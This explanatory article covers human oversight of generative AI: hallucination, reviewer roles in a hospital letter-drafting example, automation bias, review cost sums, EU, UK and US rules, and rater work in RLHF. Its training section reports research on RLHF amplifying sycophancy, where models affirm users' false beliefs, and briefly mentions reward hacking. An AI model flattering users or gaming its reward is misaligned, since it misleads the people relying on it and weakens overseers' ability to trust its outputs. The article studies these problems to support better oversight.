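# Human oversight of generative AI, from model training to daily use, and the staff training it needs

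## What human oversight of generative AI means

Human oversight of an AI system is the work done by people with the authority to judge, correct, limit or stop it. Generative AI systems produce new content, such as text, images or computer code, so much of the work of overseeing them is checking that content, for example whether a summary is true to its source or an answer is safe to act on. Responsibility for oversight is shared between the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In practice, the deployer's share often falls to whichever employee is looking at the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that companies offering chat systems warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information.

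The same paper traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, it meant an operator who had to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who authorised consequential actions; and in machine learning, someone whose answers developers used to train the model further. Because the phrase can describe both a pilot and a data labeller, an organisation that says it has a human in the loop has disclosed very little about what that person does.

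Definitions of oversight also differ in scope. ISO, the international standards body, defines it in the guidance standard ISO/IEC 42105 as "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and applies it throughout the life cycle. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to supervising a system and excludes engineering decisions. The wider definition is more useful for generative AI because some outputs reach their reader before anyone can review them. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) gives the example of chatbots, which have to answer instantly. People must then exercise control at other stages, by testing the tool fully before deployment, checking it regularly once it is live and giving users a way to report problems.

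### Why a language model's errors are hard to see

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The weights are set by training. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with selected examples and with feedback, some of it from people. None of these steps requires the finished model to check a statement against a record of facts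 before producing it. Developers can add a search tool or a database, but the model still generates its answer token by token.

Fluent content that is false, or that has no basis in the source, goes by the name of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some of it follows from the statistics of pre-training, even with training data free of errors. Their starting point is that producing valid text is at least as hard as answering yes or no to the question "is this text valid?". From this they derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate:

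err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err_IIV ("is it valid") is the rate at which the model would misjudge statements if one used its probabilities to classify them as valid or erroneous, in a test with equal numbers of each. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible but erroneous ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pre-training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too, and the error rate is at least roughly twice the misjudgement rate. Birthdays also follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

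Spelling, on the other hand, follows patterns, and models rarely get it wrong, which is why factual errors tend to appear in clean prose. Readers therefore can't rely on clumsy writing as a sign of careless content. Post-training can lower the error rate, but it can also reward confidence. Kalai and colleagues point to tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", under which a model that always guesses outscores one that signals uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who score answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. The bound applies to base models, so a buyer cannot use it to predict how often a finished product will err.

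Errors also vary from run to run. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. One good answer is therefore weak evidence about the next answer to the same question. The model can also err when the question contains the information it needs. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

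Omissions are harder still to notice. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that turns a consultant's clinic notes into a letter to the patient's family doctor. According to the notes, the consultant stopped a blood thinner and wants a kidney test in two weeks. The draft mentions the blood thinner but leaves out the test. Every sentence in it is true, and it reads like a complete letter. A false sentence might arouse suspicion, but to notice the missing test, someone has to remember the consultation or check the notes.

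### Who acts at each stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release, and notes that data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning require a lot of human labour. New Zealand's Government Chief Digital Officer uses an OECD lifecycle that begins earlier, with planning, in guidance on generative AI for public agencies. The earlier start matters for an organisation that adopts a system because the choice of task determines which errors are possible. The table combines the two accounts and adds a withdrawal stage.

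| Stage | Who acts | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Manager responsible for the task | Whether the task suits a generative system, and which errors would be intolerable |
| Training | Rater | Which labels are right and which model outputs are better |
| Testing | Tester | How the system fails, how often, and on what material |
| Release | Release approver | Whether the test results justify use, and within what limits |
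| Daily use | Reviewer | Whether to accept, edit or reject this output |
| Monitoring | Monitor | Whether errors form a pattern, and whether the system has changed |
| Withdrawal | Manager with power to stop the system | Whether to suspend it or close it down |

In the hospital's case, the first people involved are raters who work for the model's provider and have never heard of the hospital. They compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and they sometimes choose the smoother text. A software company then builds the letter tool on top of the model. At the hospital, a clinical manager decides to use the tool for routine outpatient letters but not for letters that announce a serious diagnosis. Testers run old clinic notes through it, several times each because the drafts vary, and find that it tends to leave out follow-up tests when the notes are long. The medical director, who can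 approve or refuse the release, allows the tool in two clinics on condition that every draft shows follow-up tests in a separate box.

From then on, a consultant reads each draft at the point of use, when a worker decides whether to accept, edit or reject what the system produced. Every month, a safety officer checks a sample of signed letters against the notes. In spring the software company replaces the underlying model, and the officer starts finding doses from old prescriptions in the sample. No consultant has seen more than one or two such letters. The medical director suspends the tool, the clinics go back to dictation, and the software company gets a report it can act on.

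Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this spread of work as layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a system designer monitors performance over many cases and retrains the model when it drifts, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining. Each has a remedy the others lack. A consultant can correct a letter but can't retrain the model, and the designer, who can, will learn of the faulty letters only if someone reports them.

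### Approving, watching and keeping the power to stop

The consultant, the safety officer and the medical director hold different kinds of control. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish approval from supervision by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system needs approval for each output, nothing goes out. They call this a gate, or "human in the loop". If a person watches a running system and can step in, everything goes out by default. They call this a switch, or "human on the loop". A well-known scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step below "the human has a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a reversal as one more increment, because doing nothing blocks the action at the first level and allows it at the second.

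The consultant must sign each letter before it is sent. If the hospital also let the tool send appointment reminders by itself, a clerk following them on a screen could stop it but would not approve each reminder. The safety officer's monthly sample is checked after the letters have gone out, so it can only change later ones. Limits set in advance, such as the ban on letters about serious diagnoses, work without anyone watching at the time.

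The medical director has the authority to stop the tool altogether. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the term "human in command" for this authority, which people keep even when the system runs on its own. This authority is of little use if the hospital has cancelled its dictation service, because stopping the tool would then stop the letters.

Each form of oversight has a typical way of failing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every output is the strongest control but also the slowest, and when there are too many outputs, reviewers start approving them without proper checks. Watching the system lets work continue, but reviewers become less attentive over time. Reviewing only overall performance works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the forms according to what is at stake.

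Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is not an overseer, and that a well-prepared watcher may protect people better. This is convincing as a point about job titles. But a clerk who only watches the hospital's letters go by cannot notice the missing kidney test, because the omission shows only when the letter is compared with the notes. Approval is the only form of oversight that can stop that letter, provided the approver is in a position to find the fault.

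### Four conditions

An overseer needs competence, time, information and authority. Sterz and colleagues offer a more philosophical list, in which an effective overseer has the causal power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They deliberately leave competence out of the definition because it allows a person to acquire and use the rest, and they say time pressure undermines both knowledge and power. Competence and time still belong on a practical list because an employer can provide or withhold them.

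To oversee the tool competently, the consultant must know the medicine well enough to recognise a wrong dose, and she must know how the tool fails, for instance that it drops items from long notes. Many excellent doctors won't know how the tool fails.

If comparing an AI-drafted letter with the patient's notes takes four minutes, checking a clinic's thirty letters takes two hours. A hospital that sets aside half an hour has in effect decided to send most of the letters without this check.

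Gaube and colleagues distinguish three problems with information: the relevant cue may be unavailable, the overseer may not notice it, or she may misread it. If the draft opens in one program and the notes in another, the cue is available in principle, but few people will look it up.

Authority means that an overseer's rejection takes effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. They also say that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it.

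The check can fail even when all four conditions are met, because the consultant has to want to find errors, but she also wants the letters finished. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes no one else can do the checking, and propose a second, independent overseer at a higher level. In the hospital, this is the safety officer, who reviews a monthly sample. Gaube and colleagues see a danger beyond missed errors when the conditions are not met, because the overseer is then responsible without the means to prevent harm, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

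### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Even a well-placed reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other sources, such as by approving a letter with a wrong dose. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to, such as by not adding the kidney test that a letter left out.

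Mental overload and the difficulty of verifying an output explain poor checking better than laziness does. Romeo and Conti's review lists both among the main drivers, and notes the paradox that the more accurate a system is, the more its users trust it and the less they check. After two hundred good letters, a clinician is already thinking about the next patient and only glances at the next letter. Sterz and colleagues grant that this is a rational response to a system that works reliably.

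Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Reducing one can increase the other because reviewers rarely know which drafts are wrong and must decide, from cues of varying strength, how much suspicion is enough to send a draft back. Suppose a consultant reviews 100 draft letters, 10 of which contain an error (the figures are invented). At first she trusts the drafts and sends back 4 of the faulty letters and 5 of the good ones. After a stern warning from management, she sends back anything that looks slightly odd, which includes 8 of the faulty letters and 30 of the good ones. Her catch rate, the share of faulty letters she flags, has doubled, but she now rewrites 30 good letters instead of 5, and each rewrite could introduce a new mistake.

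Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong letter does and how much work it takes to rewrite one. In this example, the warning changed how readily she rejects a draft but did not make her better at telling a faulty draft from a sound one. Putting the notes next to the draft or teaching her which items the tool tends to leave out could improve that, so that she accepts fewer faulty drafts and also rejects fewer sound ones.

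## Deciding where a person must act and what the law requires

An organisation that uses a generative system has to decide, for each task, whether someone reviews every output, a sample or none. It can decide by asking how likely an error is, how bad it would be, whether a person could detect it and whether anyone could undo it. The law already settles some of these choices, but few of them for most generative tools.

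### Four questions about an error

The questions work best when applied to one kind of error at a time. A clinic letter can misspell a street name or give ten times the right dose, and averaging these errors together would not show how to handle either. The hospital's list of errors might include wrong doses, missing follow-up tests, old diagnoses that read as current, and clumsy phrasing.

Whether anyone can undo an error depends on when they notice it. The hospital can send a second letter to correct a dose, but that helps only if someone notices the error before the patient takes the tablets. If a letter with one patient's diagnosis goes to another patient, the hospital cannot undo the disclosure once that person has read it.

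The organisation has to estimate the likelihood of error from tests on its own material, because a supplier's error rate is measured on other people's documents. The likelihood also varies within a task. For example, the letter tool drops items from long notes.

Detection is the easiest of the four to take for granted. A consultant with enough time and the patient's notes beside her can find a missing kidney test, but a manager who reads an AI-written summary of 8,000 responses to a public consultation can't tell whether it leaves out a common complaint. If her employer asks her to approve the summary, her signature adds very little oversight.

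| Output | If it is wrong | Can a reviewer tell? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter that changes a patient's medicine | Possibly lasting harm | Yes, by comparing it with the notes | Review every letter |
| Topic labels on incoming emails | A delay, then someone redirects the email | Yes, by reading the email | Review a sample |
| Notes of a routine team meeting | Minor confusion | Yes, the people who attended will notice | No formal review |
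| Summary of 8,000 consultation responses | A policy that rests on a false picture | Not by reading the summary | Check its claims against the responses, or give the task to people |

The last row matters because review can't fix every serious risk. If an error would do great harm and reviewers couldn't detect it, the organisation has to give them the information they lack, narrow the task or do the task without the system.

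Sampling shows how a system is performing but does not help the people whose outputs are not sampled. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). If reviewers notice only half of the errors in the sample, the chance that they find any falls to 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so a sample with no reported errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

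### What a review is worth

For errors that have a price, a short sum shows whether reviewing every output pays:

net saving per output = p · c · L − R

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, L the loss from an error that gets through, and R the cost of one review. In an invented example, 4% of outputs are wrong, each error that gets through costs £400 and each review costs £5. Without review, the expected loss is £16 per output. Reviewers who catch half of the errors save £8 per output, £3 more than the review costs. If they catch only a quarter, they save £4, so each review loses the organisation £1.

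The break-even catch rate is R/(p · L), or 5/16, about 31%. An organisation that has never estimated its catch rate, for instance by planting known errors in the material, can't tell whether that rate is above or below break-even.

Review can also stop being worth its cost when the system improves. If the supplier brings the error rate down to 1%, even a reviewer who catches every error saves only £4 per output, which is less than the £5 the review costs. Reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since Romeo and Conti point out that users check an accurate system less.

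Directing review at the outputs most likely to be wrong often saves money. Suppose that a fifth of the letters come from long notes and 12% of those are wrong, against 2% of the rest, so that the overall error rate is still 4%. At a 50% catch rate, reviewing a letter from long notes saves £24, while reviewing any other letter saves £4. Over 1,000 letters, reviewing everything leaves a surplus of £3,000, while reviewing only the 200 letters from long notes leaves £3,800. Even reviewers with a 25% catch rate are worth their cost on the long notes, where they save £12 per letter. The hospital could then sample the other letters to check whether their error rate is still 2%.

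The sum leaves out false alarms. If reviewers also send back 10% of the correct outputs and each needless rewrite costs £10, almost £1 of the £3 surplus disappears. The sum also assumes that all errors are equally costly. An average loss of £400 could come from 99 harmless slips and one error that costs £40,000, and reviewers who catch half of the slips but miss the expensive error save nothing, despite a respectable catch rate. The sum also leaves out a possible benefit of review, because reviewers may notice a pattern that leads the supplier to repair the system.

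The result also depends on whose losses L includes. A hospital that counts only its own costs will leave out most of the harm a wrong dose does to the patient, and some injuries can't sensibly be given a price. Legal duties exist partly because organisations would otherwise leave other people's losses out of this calculation.

### AI literacy under the amended AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. But Article 4, on AI literacy, binds providers and deployers of AI systems generally. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks.

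The AI Act's original article on AI literacy, which applied from February 2025, required organisations to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", as the comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They must still take account of people's experience and training, the context of use and the people on whom they use the system, but the article now states that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), still describes the aim as "a sufficient level", although the article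 no longer contains those words.

Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gives the reasons for the change. It states that strict obligations would not suit every kind of provider and deployer and that they burden smaller companies in particular, but that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. The recital does not discuss whether training makes staff better at finding errors, and employers can now comply without checking whether it does.

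Ordinary office use triggers the duty. *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, a Spanish press article published by Talent24h in October 2026, cites the Commission's example of employees who use ChatGPT to write advertising or translate texts. Their employer should tell them about specific risks, including hallucination. The duty can also cover contractors. No particular course is compulsory, and the National Law Review (2025) reports that the Commission expects organisations to document what they do but does not require an external certificate. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article and have had supervisory powers since August 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) advises businesses to keep training records and to link their literacy work to the systems they use.

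The amended article also provides for help, but most of it does not seem to be available yet. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* already offers more than 40 examples of courses, workshops and other initiatives, but the Commission started that collection under the old wording and does not appear to have published a set written for the new article.

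The AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. It had apparently not done so by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that member states presented their literacy work on 18 November but mentions no adopted recommendations. The Board expects to meet again in early March.

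### Oversight of high-risk systems

Two further articles deal with oversight directly. Article 14 is mainly addressed to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As Osborne Clarke's text of the Act sets out, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
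- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 specifies how many reviewers are needed only for remote biometric identification, where two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

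Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities.

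Oversight depends in practice on four conditions, which are competence, authority, information and time. Article 26 of the EU AI Act names the first two, and Article 14 deals with information, but neither explicitly requires that reviewers have enough time. One could read that requirement into Article 26's phrase "necessary support", but a deployer that gives a trained and authorised reviewer thirty seconds per case breaks no explicit rule. Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to report how many errors the overseers catch.

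These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were delayed. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only once the standards were ready, but according to Paul, Weiss, the final law dropped that mechanism, so the duties will apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready.

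Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For generative tools, this may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

### Which generative uses the rules reach

Whether a stand-alone generative system is high-risk depends on the list of sensitive areas in Annex III of the Act, not merely on its being generative. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Within them, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, including the uses described in the provider's instructions and sales material. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk, but a general chatbot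 does not become high-risk because one recruiter asks it about one applicant.

Paul, Weiss summarise the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification, which were not yet final that summer. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification through a general ban in its terms of service if its documentation, examples or marketing make a high-risk use feasible and foreseeable. It has to exclude such uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. A deployer, such as a personnel department, may also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it configures a general-purpose model to score job applications.

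The Act makes an exception for a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk and performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. Polishing the wording of a rejection letter after a recruiter has made the decision would plausibly qualify. Writing the summary that the recruiter uses to decide is much harder to fit within the exception, because an omission can determine the outcome.

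Systems that profile people can't use the exception. AI agents are generative systems that carry out actions with tools. The draft guidelines treat an agent as one combined system, so a provider can't split a hiring agent into harmless-looking steps.

The hospital's letter tool probably falls outside these rules. Annex III does not list drafting outpatient letters, and a plain drafting tool is probably not a medical device, though a version that proposes doses might be. But a missing kidney test could do more harm than a clumsy summary of a job application, so the legal category can't replace the four questions.

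Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption gives publishers a reason to say that an editor reviewed an article, but it sets no minimum number of errors the editor must find.

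### Meaningful involvement in UK and US rules

Under the fourth principle of the UK Government playbook, British public bodies should have "meaningful human control at the right stages". People must validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, and the organisation needs a strategy for meaningful intervention. Another principle calls for documented review and escalation processes, which matter when a reviewer finds a fault she has no power to fix.

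The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's old rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. These articles cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and they treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

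The old rule prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind, with a few exceptions. The new one generally allows them, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell people about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In Baum and Laux's terms, British law has moved some way from a gate towards a correction after the event.

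A council officer might decide housing applications using AI-written summaries. Her involvement is clearly meaningful if she also reads the applications and sometimes disagrees with the summaries. If she reads only the summaries, she can't tell when one has left out medical evidence, and the system may in effect have made the decision. The council still has an incentive to call her involvement meaningful, because the safeguards for automated decisions then do not apply.

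In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train and assess its operators, provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless they obtain a waiver.

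The memorandum does not bind private companies, and it excludes national security systems. However, its provisions on operators go further than the amended Article 4 because they combine training with an assessment of the people trained. That assessment could at least show whether they can do the job.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't, because they often rely on algorithms too much or too little.

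He concludes from this that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. The agency and its supplier then escape responsibility, while the blame for a bad decision falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of preventing it. *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows the pattern. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided that the score was not the determining factor and came with written warnings. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings would use the score well.

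Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People in the process can do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, or answering for the outcome. A benefits officer who rarely corrects the system may still give a claimant someone to explain her case to. These roles can justify keeping a person in the process only if the organisation is honest about which one it has in mind, and they do not support a claim that errors are caught.

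Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis and proposes institutional remedies. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes that governance should start from distrust of the overseers themselves, with duties to give reasons, limited terms, collective decisions and review by courts. The AI Act regulates the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems separately from human oversight, so a provider can't lawfully use a human reviewer to make up for an inaccurate system.

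Green's evidence applies less certainly to generative AI. Much of it concerns predictions that nobody can check on the day of the decision, such as whether a defendant will offend again. A reviewer can check a drafted letter against the notes, but other generated outputs, like the summary of 8,000 responses, are nearly as hard to check as a forecast. Green's first claim may therefore hold for one generative task and fail for another in the same organisation.

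His demand for evidence is still valid despite this objection, and the calculation above shows what evidence an organisation would have to produce. The review in the example is worth its cost at a catch rate of 50% but not at 25%. The organisation could describe its human oversight in the same words in either case.

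## Human judgement in training a model

The raters behind the hospital's letter tool sometimes chose the smoother of two answers, and a model trained on such choices will tend to write letters that read smoothly, whether or not they mention the kidney test. An organisation that adapts a model to its own work, or labels old documents to test a model, needs its own raters and faces the same problems on a smaller scale.

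### From example answers to a reward model

Developers can begin by having people write good answers to a set of questions or pick them from existing answers. Training the model further on these examples makes it more likely to produce similar answers. But good examples are slow to write, and they don't show which of two imperfect answers is worse.

Comparisons of two answers do show this. Nobody can compare every answer a model might give, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a score to any answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the widely used Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

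P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted win rates best fit the raters' choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

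The reward model learns about quality only from the raters' choices, so it also learns their shared weaknesses, such as a liking for agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. As a result, models tend to affirm what a user believes, even when it is false. This tendency is called sycophancy.

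Shapira and colleagues show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, a user states a false belief, the model before this training agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. With β at 1, the model agrees 27% of the time, and with β at 5 it agrees 65% of the time.

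How much the habit grows also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed with the false belief once in 1,000 answers would still do so in fewer than 1 in 100 after the stronger training. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often gave agreement higher scores, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score. This would stop training from making a model more sycophantic but would not remove the sycophancy it started with.

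Instead of asking raters which answers they like, developers can have answers scored against written rules. A rule might require that a letter mention every follow-up test in the notes, and a person or another model then checks each answer against it. When a model does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) regard it as natural to use one generation of model as the judge when training the next. People then use their judgement to write the rules and check the judge. Anyone can read a written rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a tendency spread across thousands of raters' comparisons. But the judge can't enforce even a well-written rule if it can't tell whether a test is missing.

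### The work of a rating team

A rating team starts with guidelines, because without them each rater will settle hard cases in their own way. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, recommend clear instructions, a defined standard for each category and worked examples. For clinic letters, the guidelines might state that a missing test is always worse than clumsy wording. The first version will have gaps. *Integrating curation into scientific publishing to train AI models* (2023) describes a team that labelled biological terms in research papers over several years and kept refining its guidelines as it found systematic mistakes.

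Raters then need training and a test. They practise on items with known answers, learn where they went wrong, and start real work only if their error rate is low enough. Testing can continue during real work. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists the usual measures, such as hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, giving raters feedback, discarding work done implausibly fast and removing raters who do poorly.

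Not every task needs specialists. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), researchers asked people without subject expertise to follow guidelines and check a model's reasoning one step at a time until they reached a wrong step. At least three people rated each item. Splitting a long judgement into short ones makes it easier for non-specialists, although they will still miss an error if they don't know the rule it breaks.

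When two raters disagree, a senior rater can decide. If the same disagreement keeps coming back, the guidelines probably need a new rule. Hiding which items are in dispute helps. *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (2024), which labelled texts by personality type, rechecked every label and sent the doubtful ones back to the raters mixed with normal items, so that nothing hinted at the expected answer. Under 15% of the items needed a second rating. Sometimes both raters have a point, and recording the split is then more honest than forcing a single label.

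In the last step, an audit, someone who did not make the labels checks a sample of them. Auditors also defer to existing labels. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) studied people who mark errors in translations. Researchers planted false error marks among the first raters' real ones and passed the texts to second raters. They expected the second raters to keep almost none of the false marks, but the median share kept was 8.8% for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German. The second pass was still useful because it raised agreement between separate groups of raters.

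Winata and colleagues found many more errors in an audit. They asked experts to label research papers that present datasets, for example by whether people or models had produced the annotations, and had a second expert check each paper's labels. They then re-examined 100 of the checked labels with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that 26% were still wrong. If those 100 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 35%. The labelling task had its own difficulties, so the figure doesn't carry over to ratings of model answers, but it shows that labels can still have a sizeable chance of being wrong after an expert has checked them.

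### Agreement beyond chance

Teams that have items rated twice usually report how often the raters agree, but the raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 letters as acceptable or not:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First rater rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 letters. Yet each of them accepts 80% of the letters, and two people who accepted 80% at random would both accept 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

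κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.375 is poor here because, as the table shows, the second rater rejects only 10 of the 20 letters the first rejects. The raters therefore agree only half the time on the faulty letters, which matter most.

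Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If each rater had accepted 50 letters and rejected 50, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A team should therefore publish the table along with kappa. Related measures for more than two raters include Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

None of these measures shows that the raters are right. Two raters who both overlook missing tests will agree about letters that leave them out. The risk of a shared mistake grows when both start from the same AI suggestion, because each may accept it instead of judging independently. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that studies which measure quality by agreement may overrate labels produced this way.

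### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Many teams now save time by letting a model propose labels for people to correct. Beck and colleagues tested how well this works by having 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI" that the researchers had chosen by hand. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

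The workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules, although those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

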